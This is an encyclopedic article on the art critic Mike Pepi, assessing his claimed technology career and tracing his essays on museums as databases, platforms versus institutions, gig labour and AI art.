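# Mike Pepi: art critic and writer on technology and culture

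## Mike Pepi's two careers: technology work and art criticism

Mike Pepi is a New York art critic and essayist who, by his own account, has also worked in the technology industry for almost twenty years. He writes, mostly for art magazines, about what happens to museums and other institutions when they imitate digital platforms or come to depend on them. His 2014 essay on this subject, which focused on museums, grew into the book *Against Platforms: Surviving Digital Utopia*, published by Melville House in January 2025.

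Pepi writes about Silicon Valley as someone who works in the technology industry, whereas much criticism of it comes from academics and journalists outside it. The details of his technology work are much harder to establish than what he has written.

### The "double life"

Pepi (2025) briefly describes his technology career in the introduction to *Against Platforms*. He says he has worked in tech "for almost twenty years" and adds, "yes, I am complicit". Counting back from the book's 2024 copyright date, he would have started around 2005. He says he was close to venture capital, which funds start-ups in exchange for a share of them, and describes a "double life" over the same period as a critic in close contact with cultural institutions. Those institutions were then rushing to digitise, under pressure from a Silicon Valley marketing campaign to adopt networked technology or become obsolete.

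In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents on mass surveillance by the US government, and in 2018 newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. Neither scandal was news to Pepi, who writes that many people in the field already knew such surveillance was standard practice. He took satisfaction in seeing the mainstream press stop flattering the industry. Pepi is claiming inside knowledge here, though a well-read outsider could have written the same thing in 2024.

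The book critic Steve Donoghue doubts that Pepi has had two careers. In *Against Platforms by Mike Pepi*, published in Open Letters Review, Donoghue dismisses "technologist", the book jacket's word for Pepi, as an empty job title like "futurist", and concludes that Pepi has "just been a freelance tech journalist for a long time". He offers no evidence for this. His description of Pepi's double life is also slightly off, because he has Pepi working in tech while writing about tech, when Pepi's other work was criticism near cultural institutions. Pepi's bylines don't look like a technology reporter's, since nearly every outlet in his author notes is an art or culture magazine.

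Pepi's bylines don't confirm that he works in technology, however, and every description of that work seems to come from him or his publisher. Penguin Random House's *Against Platforms* (2025), the book's sales page, calls him a "technologist and author" who identifies with the "tech left", people who grew up with digital technology and want to turn it to progressive ends. Live Science's *Mike Pepi* repeats that wording. Scratching the Surface (2025), a podcast that interviewed Pepi that March, calls him a "critic and technologist". Notes written independently of the book don't mention technology work. SFMOMA's *Mike Pepi*, a contributor note on the San Francisco museum's now-closed Open Space site, describes him as writing criticism in New York, and Frieze calls him simply a writer.

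The evidence favours Pepi's account over Donoghue's, but only moderately, since nobody independent has confirmed the particulars. A suspicious reader could conclude that Pepi's identity as a technologist was invented for marketing. But someone leading a double life would keep the two jobs apart in public, and anyone who invented a twenty-year career in print, under their own name, would risk being contradicted by supposed colleagues. Donoghue is right that "technologist" is vague, since it could describe someone who writes code, manages a product or sells advertising.

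No public author note or institutional page, including those from SFMOMA, Frieze and his publisher, lists a school, degree, employer or specific technology job for Pepi.

### Platforms, institutions and the ideas behind them

Pepi's criticism rests on a contrast between platforms and institutions. A platform, such as Uber or Facebook, is a digital service that connects users and sets the terms on which they exchange goods, work or information. An institution, such as a museum, library or university, is a lasting organisation with a public purpose and its own rules. Pepi thinks it is a serious mistake to treat platforms as a newer version of institutions, even though both can gather large numbers of people and distribute culture. Open Letters Review quotes a passage from the book in which the difference is that citizens can change what a government does through its institutions, while users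 of a private platform have no comparable way to change what it does.

Platform capitalism is an economic order in which companies profit by owning platforms and collecting data from their users. Pepi describes it as a combination of free-market capitalism and two beliefs about technology. Techno-utopianism, the belief that technology alone will make society more equal and democratic, makes the platforms look good. Its internet-era form, which Pepi calls digital utopianism, is the book's main target. Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change along a path that people can do little to change, makes the platforms look inevitable.

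People are often both determinists and utopians about technology, but a person can be one without the other. In *Tool Time*, a 2019 essay for the New York arts centre The Shed, Pepi gives the example of Jack Burnham, a critic and curator who in 1969 urged artists to treat art as data and software. Burnham warned that museums risked becoming obsolete if they refused to follow. Pepi classes him as a determinist and not a utopian. Burnham thought the change was coming whatever museums did, and he showed some awareness that people could abuse software on a huge scale.

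Institutional critique is an artistic practice, begun in the 1960s and 1970s, that takes museums, galleries and collectors as its subject. An artist might, for example, make a piece about who sits on a museum's board. In *Tool Time*, Pepi extends the term to artists who use software to criticise the technology industry. This makes sense if technology companies now have some of the power over culture that museums used to have, which is roughly what Pepi has argued since 2014.

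### Early reviews

Before that, Pepi reviewed gallery shows. The best dated example is *Art About the Art World*, published in September 2013 in The Brooklyn Rail, a New York journal of art and culture. The show, at the gallery Freight + Volume, gathered artists who attack the art market. Michael Scoggins had made giant sheets of notebook paper with insults for collectors. Alex Gingrow had painted the gossip of powerful dealers in the exact format of gallery wall labels. Karen Finley invited visitors to cover a wall with their own complaints. At the centre were drawings by William Powhida and Jade Townsend, including a mock-medieval battle scene. In it, conceptualists fire on traditional studios, a lightly disguised New Museum ships shiny objects out of its back door, and the art fairs preside over the scene from the top.

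Pepi enjoyed the drawings but doubted the protest's apparent assumption that art had been pure before the market corrupted it. Ad Reinhardt's 1946 cartoon of the New York art scene already showed two fish, marked "art" and "business", fighting. Pepi then lists bitter complaints that sound contemporary, about pictures locked away like securities and dealers growing rich on dead artists, before revealing that the critic Julius Meier-Graefe wrote them in 1904. Meier-Graefe blamed the separation of art from religion. Pepi doesn't endorse that diagnosis or propose another. His point is that each generation of disgruntled artists has imagined a better bohemia in the past.

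Technology hardly figures in the 2013 review, except as a source of metaphors. Pepi writes that Finley's wall has a "read/write imperative" and that the show's natural audience is an "iPhone proletariat" stirred up by the Occupy protests. The review's distrust of nostalgia does carry over into his later work. He ends the book's introduction by asking for new institutions and explicitly not for the return of the old ones, a position consistent with the review.

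The Brooklyn Rail's contributor page, *Michael Pepi*, uses the longer form of his name and lists four more reviews. One treats a show of sculpture influenced by Richard Artschwager, at the David Nolan Gallery, as an attempt to define the "Artschwagerian wit" that people mention but rarely explain. Another starts from *Seedbed*, Vito Acconci's performance of the early 1970s, in which the artist lay hidden under a gallery ramp and spoke to visitors through loudspeakers. A third covers a 2014 exhibition by the Berlin-based conceptual artist Jason Dodge. The fourth, on the New Museum's 2015 Triennial, takes a different approach, opening with a remark the media theorist Alexander Galloway made at the launch of a book on the internet, that art no longer really operates as a vanguard.

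Pepi's other early outlets included The Straddler, where he was a contributing editor, along with Artwrit, Big Red & Shiny, The New Criterion and The New Inquiry. SFMOMA lists them but gives no titles or dates for the pieces. The range is odd for a young critic, since The New Criterion is a conservative arts review and The New Inquiry is a left-wing online magazine.

### Frieze, Artforum and the other magazines

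The better-known outlets on Pepi's list are contemporary art publications. Artforum and Art in America are American magazines of features and exhibition reviews, and gallerists, curators and artists read them closely. Spike is a European art magazine that favors essays and polemic. Spike Art Magazine's *Machina Lucida* quotes a piece by Pepi from the magazine's Fall 2023 issue on AI, and Spike Art Magazine's *Mike Pepi* lists an essay from September 2024. e-flux Journal's *Art Ontologies of Silicon Valley* (2016) describes the journal as a monthly of essays available online, as a PDF and in print. It is closer to an academic journal than to a magazine of reviews. Frieze publishes profiles, interviews, opinion and reviews. The same company runs art fairs, the kind of event that Powhida and Townsend had drawn at the top of their farce, in London, Los Angeles, New York and Seoul.

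The claim that Pepi has written for Artforum is poorly supported. Momus, an art-criticism site that had him on its podcast, and Scratching the Surface both list Artforum among the places he has published, but neither names an article, and no Artforum piece by him has turned up. The Momus list matches SFMOMA's earlier one almost word for word, but with Artforum in place of Artwrit and Spike in place of Big Red & Shiny. Pepi did write for Spike, so the Artforum change could also be a legitimate update, or it could be a mistake.

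Frieze is on firmer ground. Frieze's *Mike Pepi*, the magazine's author page, lists five articles and a round-table discussion.

The earliest article, *Could There Ever Be an AI Artist?* (Pepi, 2018), opens with Leon Battista Alberti, the Renaissance writer who set down the rules of linear perspective. Pepi suggests that those rules were already a kind of machine intelligence, because they taught viewers to trust an image for its measurements. He next reviewed a show that ran at the Museum of Modern Art in New York from March to June 2019 (MoMA, *New Order*, 2019). The museum used its own collection to show how digital systems remain tied to physical matter, and the review's summary line refers to an "intentionally loose" definition of technology. In a third article, on Palantir, Microsoft and Google, Pepi locates the new resistance to technology companies among their own workers, a group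 he claims to belong to.

In *The Meme Accounts Upending the Art World's Class System*, a Frieze article from about 2020, Pepi sorts satirical Instagram accounts by what their makers want. He writes that the people behind @jerrygogosian and @freeze_magazine mock the big galleries but would be thrilled to be invited to the party, and that their jokes reinforce the galleries' standing. He prefers the artist Brad Troemel, who tells other artists to stop waiting for a gallery and earns an income from subscribers on Patreon. This preference is in tension with Pepi's later book, because Troemel's way out of the art world runs through two platforms, and the book's introduction describes offering people a way round institutions as Silicon Valley's main selling point. Pepi conceded in the article that social media had damaged art criticism as a trade, but he still counted it a gain that artists could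 get past the art world's class filters.

The last two pieces concern generative AI, meaning systems trained on large amounts of existing material to produce new text, images, sound or code. Pepi (2022), in *Stories We Missed*, calls AI art "a terminus" and says the image generator Midjourney gets boring after about 25 minutes. The article argues that these machines can only remix existing media, never make anything new. It separately argues that a work becomes art when recognised authorities accredit it, and that these authorities still expect a human author, so even an impressive AI image needs their approval. The second argument is better because it would hold even if the first were false. Pepi also saw that this argument might fail if audiences stopped caring who or what had made the work.

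The critic Ben Davis challenged the first argument the following year in Frieze's *Can Machine Creativity Truly Exist?*, a discussion among five curators, artists and writers. Pepi called large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "essentially just a parlour trick" and thought the hype was at its peak. Davis answered that the systems were plainly creative, more so than nearly all people, and that human art matters partly because humans are limited, so there are only so many paintings by Van Gogh. Pepi did not answer this directly, but asked whether people were "giving a free pass to machine creativity" because it falls outside the humanist tradition. Pepi's forecast about the hype was wrong, and the book's introduction later described generative AI as perhaps the final project in Silicon Valley's vision of a fully automated world. Pepi and Davis agreed about work.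 Pepi expected things to "get bad" in fields such as graphic design, where people sell their labour piece by piece, because the institutions that might prevent it did not exist.

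## 2011 to 2016: essays on museums, databases and software

### The New York circle

Pepi worked out his view of platforms in conversation with artists and other writers before he published it. One was Joshua Citarella, an artist who now hosts a podcast. In the podcast's listing, *Doomscroll w/ Joshua Citarella*, he dates their "on-going dialogue" about the ideology behind platforms from 2011. He names Brad Troemel, the artist whose escape from the gallery system Pepi later praised in Frieze, as another member of the circle. Citarella thinks the political left had a blind spot about platforms, which he traces to the 1960s counterculture and to libertarian ideas the left took up then.

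Pepi himself suggests a later start. In a January 2025 interview on the podcast Tasteland, he said that he and Citarella had been loosely collaborating on these ideas for "around 10 years", or since about 2015. Both dates could be right, since friends may talk for years before calling it collaboration. Pepi's 2013 gallery review barely touches on technology, so if the conversations did begin in 2011, they took a while to influence his criticism.

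In *Heavy Machinery* (2018), on SFMOMA's Open Space, Pepi describes Cloud-Based Institutional Critique as a small group of artists, writers and technologists who began meeting in New York in 2014 and kept talking online between meetings. He still found it hard to categorise. SFMOMA calls it a reading group that he organises. The date has some outside support from the CV of the artist João Enxuto (2025), which lists an article titled "Cloud-based Institutional Critique" that Zachary Kaplan published in August 2014 on the site of Rhizome, a New York organisation for digital art.

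Pepi explains the group's purpose: "We had been trained to critique institutions, but what about platforms?" Artists had attacked museum trustees and gallery prices for decades but had much less to say about Google. Pepi recalls that few serious criticisms of platforms reached discussions of art at the time, and that many people in museums, lacking a good argument for the institution on its own terms, settled for a vague model called "the digital". He concedes that some people on the left and some disillusioned internet artists were already sceptical of Silicon Valley. The remaining task was to bring that scepticism into the museum, which Pepi tried to do at the end of 2014.

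### "Is a Museum a Database?"

*Is a Museum a Database?* (Pepi, 2014), published in e-flux journal in December, opens with *Art Project 2023*, a science-fiction multimedia performance by Enxuto and Erica Love. It imagines the future of the Google Art Project, Google's real effort to put high-resolution images of museum works online. In the performance, Google buys the Whitney Museum's Marcel Breuer building in New York and turns it into a physical interface for the images. Algorithms read each visitor's profile and choose the art for the rooms. People with doctorates in art history leave universities for well-paid jobs as guides.

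Then Google finds the building too expensive to maintain and puts up a 3D-printed replica. Small errors appear in the image files. Works begin to vanish from the backup servers, and within months they are all gone. Enxuto and Love presented the piece at the Whitney itself in 2014, according to Enxuto. A museum administrator could defend nearly every step before the collapse as wider access or lower cost.

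Pepi admitted that the question in his title was "a ridiculous provocation on its face". He worried that museums had begun to run themselves as if they were databases, though he didn't expect them to literally become databases.

A database stores information as records with the same fields, so that software can find, sort and update them. A request for matching records is called a query. Pepi says a good database is consistent, atomic, scalable and easily searchable. "Atomic" means that each field holds a single item, such as one date. Databases are designed for whoever makes the next query, and Pepi stresses that the records usually feed an application that predicts or optimises something. He thinks computer storage, though called "memory", has little in common with the memory that a museum constructs when it asks visitors to look back.

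One of the essay's illustrations, a model of Breuer's building that Enxuto and Love made for *Art Project 2023*, shows the difference. Its caption is already close to a database record, with the artists' names, the date 2013, the material (gypsum powder) and the dimensions, 6.75 by 6.25 by 7.5 inches. A search for gypsum or for works from 2013 would find it. A museum would add a few more fields. The Whitney Museum's (2023) online record for a digital work by Auriea Harvey has an accession number, a credit line and an "API" entry, a reference for other software to use.

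A curator could put the same model beside a photograph of the real building and explain that, in the story, the replica replaces the museum because its new owner won't pay for the upkeep. She could add Breuer's 1963 remark, quoted by Enxuto and Love, that a museum should not look like an office building. Viewers could then see that the model's size matters because a great museum has shrunk to fit on a desk, which they couldn't work out from the words "gypsum powder".

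One could reply that the record could include a field for the curator's text. Pepi's answer comes from Lev Manovich, a media theorist whose 2001 book *The Language of New Media* described the database as a cultural form. Manovich accepted that databases can support narrative, but saw nothing in their form that would produce one. Somebody has to write the story, and a search can return the object without it. The extra field also can't easily reproduce an exhibition's order, in which one object changes how a visitor sees the next. This difference is real, but smaller than Pepi's title suggests.

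Museums went along with this partly out of fear. Pepi describes digital specialists warning them that they would become irrelevant unless they innovated. Museums couldn't match companies built for the internet, so people judged administrators by how quickly they imitated those companies. The Museum of Modern Art's new director of digital content and strategy announced the goal of "achieving scale for the Museum's programs". At the South by Southwest festival in Texas, digital staff from major museums asked how their institutions could compete for engagement online. One of them, Willa Köerner of SFMOMA, said that comments from friends and even strangers often meant more to people than an expert's view.

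Some of the pressure was more ordinary, since visitors had phones and the Metropolitan Museum's iPhone app needed structured data. Pepi grants that this was logical.

His most interesting explanation is guilt. Critics had spent much of the twentieth century accusing museums of passing off Western taste as universal history. Data seemed to offer an escape from that charge, since a list of search results has no visible author and seems neutral. Pepi calls this neutrality a convenient myth. People chose the fields and decided what counts as a match, and the user sees neither decision. Guilt would explain why a curator who disliked corporate influence might still welcome a corporate technology. But Pepi doesn't quote any curator who reasoned this way, so the explanation remains a plausible guess about motives.

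Pepi thinks museums lose both an experience and control. He argues that a museum marks off a space where visitors can "step out of time", and cites a warning from the curator Daniel Palmer that online images lack the physical presence of the work and the contemplation a gallery allows. His example of lost control is Google Glass, a computer worn as glasses. To adapt its collection to Glass, a museum has to make the works searchable by image recognition, in a format that Google dictates. The museum hands over its content and prestige in return for a brief spectacle on hardware that Pepi expected to be obsolete soon.

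The loss of control is the more convincing worry, but it has less to do with databases than Pepi implies. A museum can scan its collection without depending on a private company to show it. It can put the pictures on its own website, with its own scholars' notes, and let anyone download them. Pepi mentions MoMA's online collection, the Getty's Open Content Program and the Metropolitan Museum's digital archives, and accepts that such data mostly represent physical holdings rather than replace them. He would answer that "open" files still travel through privately owned networks, whose owners decide what people find. That is a reason to be careful about distribution, but it doesn't count against digitising.

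The case for digitised collections is also stronger than Pepi's brief treatment suggests. He concedes that a database can largely take over the museum's old job of presenting art history object by object for study. A student who lives far from New York, or a scholar who wants to compare two hundred prints, may get more from a good online catalogue than from one visit. Pepi also borrows a subtler defence from the philosopher Boris Groys, who argues that a digital image file is invisible until someone displays it, so every showing is a kind of performance and curators have more to do with a file than with a painting. On this view, digitisation could strengthen the museum, provided the museum stages these showings.

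Pepi has better evidence of museums' ambitions than of the results. He cites a press release, a conference panel and the vocabulary of museum technologists, which show that some museums wanted to behave more like technology companies. He gives no figures on visitors or scholarship, and no example of a museum that digitised its collection and then neglected its exhibitions. In e-flux's *Is the Museum a Database?*, a post on its discussion site, the journal described the essay as an "urgent critique of the digitalization of museum archives". That description leaves out the stronger half of the argument, which is about who sets the terms once the archive is digital. Pepi returned to the power of platforms over institutions in 2018, in *Heavy Machinery*.

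### The Data Issue of DIS Magazine

In 2015 Pepi and the writer Marvin Jordan guest-edited an issue on data for DIS, an online art magazine. Their editorial, *Introduction to Too Big To Scale*, calls "big data" a "cringeworthy buzzword" and complains that critics had spent too long looking at screens. Jordan and Pepi write that the most interesting things were happening off screen, "in cables and wire, in climate-controlled data centers", and in software such as Hadoop and MapReduce, which splits a very large computation among many machines working at once.

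In the museum essay, Pepi had worried a good deal about pictures of art on screens. Now he and Jordan write that access to cultural objects as images is far from the most revolutionary thing about digital technology. They borrow the term "datalogical turn" from a group of sociologists who argued that people had become "walking sensor platforms", giving off data in their daily lives. If that is right, even someone who never visits any website ends up in databases.

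The editorial lists 25 contributions. Trevor Paglen, an artist, showed a place where an undersea cable tapped by the US National Security Agency comes ashore. Dorothy Howard, a Wikipedia editor, wrote about the unpaid labour behind the encyclopedia. Another contribution, *"Big Bang Data" Revisited* (Subirós, Manovich and colleagues, 2015), is an email discussion between Manovich, the curator Olga Subirós, Jordan and Pepi about a touring exhibition on data that had opened in Barcelona in May 2014.

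Paglen's subject fits the editors' claim best, because Edward Snowden's leaks had shown that much surveillance took place at the cables, where users could not see it. Other contributors focused on what users see on screen, such as Rafaël Rozendaal, who discussed his web browser plugin. The contents page of DIS Magazine's *The Data Issue* (2015) also lists an essay by Kate Losse on the start-up as a cult, which is more about how technology companies treat their employees than about data. Pepi took up that subject the following year.

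### "Asynchronous!"

Pepi's *Asynchronous! On the Sublime Administration of the Everyday* (e-flux journal 74, June 2016) takes a distinction from computer chip design and applies it to work.

An ordinary processor is synchronous, which means that each step begins on the tick of a shared clock. The clock ticks billions of times a second, but the ticks have to be far enough apart for the slowest step to finish, so the faster parts of the chip spend time waiting. An asynchronous chip has no shared clock, and each part starts as soon as the work it depends on is done. Sutherland and Ebergen (2002) made the case for such chips in *Computers without Clocks*, a Scientific American article they wrote while working on them at Sun Microsystems, a computer company. Pepi borrows their comparison with a bucket brigade, a line of people who pass pails of water from hand to hand.

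In an invented example, Ann, Ben and Carl have to pass ten buckets along a line. Ann and Carl each need 1 second per bucket, and Ben, in the middle, needs 3.

- **With a shared beat**, everyone has to move at Ben's pace, one pass every 3 seconds. The first bucket takes 9 seconds to get through and the other nine follow at 3-second intervals, so the job takes 36 seconds.
- **Without the beat**, Ann and Carl work at their own speed, but every bucket still goes through Ben. He needs 30 seconds for ten buckets. Add a second for Ann at the start and a second for Carl at the end, and the job takes 32 seconds.
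- **With skipping**, Ann hands a bucket straight to Carl whenever Ben is busy. The job takes 14 seconds, and Ben carries only four of the ten buckets.

Removing the clock saves 4 seconds here, and skipping Ben saves another 18. Pepi describes the two changes as one asynchronous principle, "let the fast move faster and the slow drag down only themselves", but most of what troubles him about it comes from the skipping. Being skipped gives Ben a rest if he earns a fixed wage, but cuts his pay by 60% if he is paid by the bucket.

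The idea had little commercial success as hardware, because clocked chips were simpler to design and buyers wanted something reliable. Pepi also thinks asynchronous methods are more efficient only when each action has come to need so few resources that deciding the order isn't worth any. He claims the principle spread beyond chips anyway. Companies that rent server space from Amazon pay only for what they use. Programmers write "non-blocking" code, in which a task can start before earlier tasks have finished. Several people can edit a Google document at once.

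Pepi then extends the argument to people. Uber treats drivers much as Amazon treats server space, as capacity that costs nothing while idle. The company recruited them with the slogan "No shifts, no boss, no limits". Pepi replies that orders from everywhere are "still orders", and that a driver who can work at any time earns nothing while waiting. He also quotes J. P. Morgan's description of platforms as "unbundling a job into discrete tasks", and reports that the bank and other investors had put $9.4 billion into the platform economy since 2010.

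Pepi says little about why drivers might want this arrangement. A person with small children or a second job may want the freedom the slogan offers and prefer it to a shift with a guaranteed wage. Pepi's objection is strongest for people who depend on the platform for most of their income, because the platform has shifted the risk of slow periods onto them.

Pepi uses the term "sublime administration" for management that keeps its power "while not appearing to seek it". He finds it in several methods fashionable among software companies. In agile development, teams build a product in short cycles and adjust as they go. Lean managers release a product early, measure how customers respond and revise their plans. Holacracy, the most extreme of them, replaces managers with self-governing circles of employees. Pepi thinks all these methods promise workers autonomy while treating human limits as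 bottlenecks to remove.

This is the loosest part of the essay. An agile team normally works in "sprints" of fixed length and meets at set times, which is much closer to a shared beat than to Pepi's clockless line. Its members usually draw a salary, so they are paid even on a slow day. Managers describe both them and Uber drivers as empowered, but the two groups have little else in common. Pepi doesn't show that anyone at Uber took the idea from chip design, and employers were paying by the piece long before there were computers. The bucket brigade is a good way to see what platforms do to labour, but a thin history of where the practice came from.

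Pepi gives one very good example of software management moving into another industry. In 2015 Ford, which had perfected the assembly line, hired Pivotal Software, a specialist in agile development, to change how its computing department worked. A manager at Pivotal said that Ford was thinking "beyond just cars" and had realised it had to become more of a software company.

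## 2017 to 2024: from museums to a general critique of platforms

By 2016 Pepi had criticised museums for copying technology companies, and technology companies for treating workers like server space. He began to treat these as one problem after the public had also turned against Silicon Valley.

In *Is a Database a Museum?*, an essay for the Canadian Centre for Architecture's 2019 book *The Museum Is Not Enough*, Pepi dates that turn to 2017. He attributes it mainly to the #DeleteUber campaign and the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

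Pepi gives the right year for #DeleteUber but exaggerates the strike behind it. On 28 January 2017, New York taxi drivers protested against President Trump's ban on immigration from seven Muslim-majority countries. Pepi calls this a general strike, but the union's announcement, reproduced by Fortune (2017), asked drivers to stop work at one airport from 6 to 7 in the evening. Pepi also says the anger arose because Uber drivers kept working. Farber (2017), in *This Is the Guy Who Started the #DeleteUber Protest*, traces it more specifically to Uber's announcement that it was turning off surge pricing, its higher fares at busy times, which led people to accuse it of trying to profit from the stoppage. More than 200,000 customers deleted their accounts within a week, according to Shen (2017), in *200,000 Users Have Left Uber in the #DeleteUber Protest*.

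Pepi misdates the Cambridge Analytica scandal by a year. The firm harvested the Facebook data in 2014, and the main newspaper reports appeared on the weekend of 17 March 2018 (Owen 2018). The correct date is better for Pepi, because it shows that he raised the issue before the reports appeared. In *Heavy Machinery*, his first general essay on platforms, published that January, he wrote that a small team at Facebook knew more about American voters than most groups in Washington.

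Pepi thinks the public missed the point of both episodes, because Uber and Facebook were doing what their business models required. His argument is persuasive about Facebook, though Owen notes that others made it the same weekend. He is less careful about Uber, claiming without a source that a driver who took one afternoon off to support a strike "could lose a month of earnings", a figure that seems far too high.

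### Platforms against institutions

*Heavy Machinery* introduced a series that Pepi assembled for SFMOMA's Open Space. Some of the contributors came from his New York discussion group. One contributor, the artist Agnieszka Kurant, worked with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where companies pay people to do very small online tasks. Kurant says in *Assembly Line / Animal Internet* (2018) that these workers often earn less than a dollar an hour. Kurant paid them for selfies, used an algorithm to merge thousands of these into metal-coated sculptures, and promised the workers a share of any sale.

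Pepi's introduction sets out the contrast between platforms and institutions that he later used in *Against Platforms*. He starts from the theorist Benjamin Bratton's definition of a platform as something without plans of its own, on which other people can carry out theirs. Pepi then proposes that an institution's priority is the quality of what it produces, while a platform's is the efficiency of its transmission.

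The first concerns storage. An institution preserves something that people have agreed is valuable, and how it does so is secondary. "A library is useful because it stores books", Pepi writes. Photography itself is not especially important to Instagram, which exists because phones got cameras and people wanted to look at pictures on them. Pepi thinks this is where the word "content" comes from, and that it means anything that matters less than the system that delivers it.

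Institutions can also survive without an audience, as empty cathedrals and museums do, but a platform with no active users has nothing to sell. Its owners therefore have to keep people using it, and they don't much mind what people say as long as they say it on the platform. Pepi calls this an ideology of indifference.

Finally, when an institution such as a museum or a church imposes a view, its critics can trace the view to its source and refute it. Google mostly controls how people reach an answer and doesn't vouch for the answer itself. Pepi says the big platforms "can't be proven wrong — they're how you do the proof".

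The contrast between a library and a search engine works well when someone wants to read about, say, a railway strike in the 1920s. A library may have bought a book on the strike in 1975 and kept it, although nobody has borrowed it for fifteen years. A librarian chose that book, and a reader who thinks the collection favours the railway owners can see what is missing and complain to somebody. A search engine only ranks pages that other people have put online. If the last page about the strike disappears, so does the result, and the reader can't easily find out why one page came first.

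It works less well for an ordinary public library, where staff regularly throw out books that nobody borrows and count visits to defend the budget. Pepi's ideal library is closer to a national or university collection. Search engines aren't indifferent to content either, since their engineers work to push spam down the rankings. "Indifference" is fair only in the narrower sense that a company can earn as much from a false or cruel post as from a good one if people look at it. Since 2024, Google has also put AI-written answers above many of its results. A reader can prove those answers wrong, so Pepi's line about proof is now dated.

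Wikipedia is a harder case because it fits both definitions. It is a digital service on which strangers exchange work under set terms, and any editor can replace any part of an article, which is the modular design that Pepi attributes to platforms. But a charity runs it, mainly on donations and without advertising. Articles stay up regardless of how many people read them. The rules are public, editors debate them openly, and anyone can look up who changed a sentence and when. Wikipedia needs active volunteers to keep its articles from decaying, but it doesn't need to hold readers' attention in order to sell it. Kurant, in Pepi's series, mentions it as collective work for the public good.

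If Wikipedia is mostly an institution, then ownership and income explain more of Pepi's contrast than technical form does. He comes close to saying so when he writes that institutions "insulate themselves from pure market logic". But he spends more of the essay on form, describing platforms as light and modular and institutions as heavy and fixed. He also writes that platforms aim to destroy institutions, which goes further than his examples support. One example is GoFundMe, where people ask strangers to help with medical bills that insurance has left them with, but the site isn't destroying insurance. The same passage contains a better claim, that platforms grow in the gaps institutions leave.

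SFMOMA, which published the essay, didn't preserve everything either. At the end of 2021 it closed Open Space, which had called itself a "hybrid publishing platform" inside a big museum. *From Blogs to Bots*, an article on museum publishing, recounts that staff and artists spoke out against the cuts. The old essays stayed online, but the museum stopped paying for anything new. This is a form of preservation, but Pepi also says that institutions require commitment and maintenance.

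### Why institutional critique had the wrong target

Pepi thinks the artists who practised institutional critique failed first by their own standards. Museums absorbed and exhibited their attacks, and the artists needed museums to reach an audience, much as people now complain about Facebook on Facebook.

Pepi argues that by 2018 power had moved away from museums, which were criticising themselves just when they were "no longer the true threat". Technology promoters had taken up the artists' old complaints about elitism and exclusion, but they wanted to replace museums with software, while the artists had mostly wanted to improve them. An artist who repeated the 1970s critique could therefore end up helping Google. Pepi proposes asking the same questions of platforms instead, and suggests that the institution may be the best form of organisation for resisting them.

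This is a good account of how a critique can change sides, but it underrates the power museums still have over artists and the influence of their donors. In 2019, for example, Warren Kanders resigned as vice-chair of the Whitney Museum's board after months of protest over his company's sale of tear gas. The protest was a successful example of very traditional institutional critique. Pepi may be right that platforms deserve more attention, but museums can still do harm.

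### Money, metrics and the digital museum

In 2018 Pepi appeared on a panel called "Is the Museum a Database?" at the School of Visual Arts in New York, according to Enxuto, who lists Zach Blas and Chrissie Iles as the other speakers. Pepi reversed the question in the 2019 essay, where he also describes his 2014 museum essay as part media theory and part "elaborate troll" and adds an explanation that the earlier piece mostly lacked.

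Pepi takes his new explanation, money, from the work of Enxuto and Erica Love. Foundations and donors want a museum to demonstrate its impact. It can do so only with numerical data, and the cheapest way to collect that data is to put sensors and connected devices in the galleries. In 2015 the Guggenheim installed a hundred Bluetooth beacons, which tracked visitors in real time and sent them tips about nearby works. Such a project is a small research expense for a technology company, but it can be a matter of survival for a museum short of funds.

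In 2014 Pepi explained museums' behaviour mainly by fear of irrelevance and guilt about the past. The funding argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes or feels. A director who dislikes Google and feels no guilt still has to fill in the grant report. But Pepi doesn't show why the report should require surveillance. Museums can measure attendance with a counter at the door and collect opinions with a questionnaire, and he names no foundation that asked for more.

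The essay's larger historical claim is more speculative. Pepi says museums once gave ideological support to industrial capitalism and the state, and could now do the same for platform capitalism. This at least shows that he isn't defending museums as innocent victims. He also says engineers "deeply fear" people's connection to art because they can't reproduce it in an application, but he quotes no engineer who feels this way.

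He doesn't want them to give up computers either. "We can, however, have an institution that is digital", he writes, provided nobody models it on venture capital and surveillance. Its machines should add to the institution's work, not replace it. This departs from the formal contrast in *Heavy Machinery*, since it implies that the problem is how people fund and use the software. But he gives no example of such an institution and doesn't say who would pay for it, which is a serious gap in an argument about money.

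### Art made with technology

Pepi was also working out how a critic should judge art that uses these tools. In *Art and Technology Criticism* (Wetmore, 2018), an episode of the Momus podcast, he and the critic Nora N. Khan discussed a field that tends to praise novelty. Khan said it was very hard to criticise a tool that people present as neutral when it is "a piece of social engineering". According to Momus, they agreed that tools can't be separated from the people who make them.

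Khan then curated *Manual Override*, an exhibition at The Shed in New York that ran from 13 November 2019 to 12 January 2020. Pepi wrote the essay *Tool Time: How Technology Uses Us* for the accompanying online collection, which The Shed describes as its first digital publication. The essay has a 2019 copyright, and one footnote cites a web page that Pepi consulted on 10 December, so he finished it after the show had opened.

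Pepi begins with the hopes of the 1960s. In October 1966 the artist Robert Rauschenberg and the engineer Billy Klüver staged *9 Evenings*, a series of performances in a New York armoury. For one of them, Rauschenberg wired tennis rackets to the lighting so that each hit turned off a floodlight, until the players were in the dark. The critic Jack Burnham shared these hopes and staged an exhibition called *Software* at the Jewish Museum in 1970. By 1980 he had changed his mind, writing that the results of such collaborations ranged "from mediocre to disastrous" and conceding that the hostile reviewers had been partly right.

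Pepi thinks the collaborations failed because they put technology above the artist, giving artists new powers but no way to criticise it. His alternative is Lynn Hershman Leeson, who began filming herself in 1984. In *The Electronic Diaries* she talks to a camcorder about her childhood, eating disorder and cancer. She also records the machine's effect on her, whereas Burnham had written about what machines might do for art. About halfway through, she admits that she no longer believes anything is true unless a camera or computer has mediated it.

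She later worked with the drug company Novartis on an antibody whose amino acids spell LYNNHERSHMAN. Pepi approves because she stayed in charge throughout. That does little to distinguish the project from those of the 1960s, when a Los Angeles museum paired artists with companies such as Kaiser Steel, and he doesn't examine the terms on which Novartis took part.

Pepi's newest example is *Shame Space* (2019) by Martine Syms. Visitors text a phone number, and a chatbot called Mythiccbeing replies with remarks that Pepi finds menacing and funny. According to The Shed, the conversation also changes the images on four screens. Pepi quotes Bratton's warning that artists who expose surveillance often just repeat it "in miniature". He thinks Syms avoids this by making the tool strange. But he says art critical of technology usually arrives too early for anyone to notice or too late to change anything.

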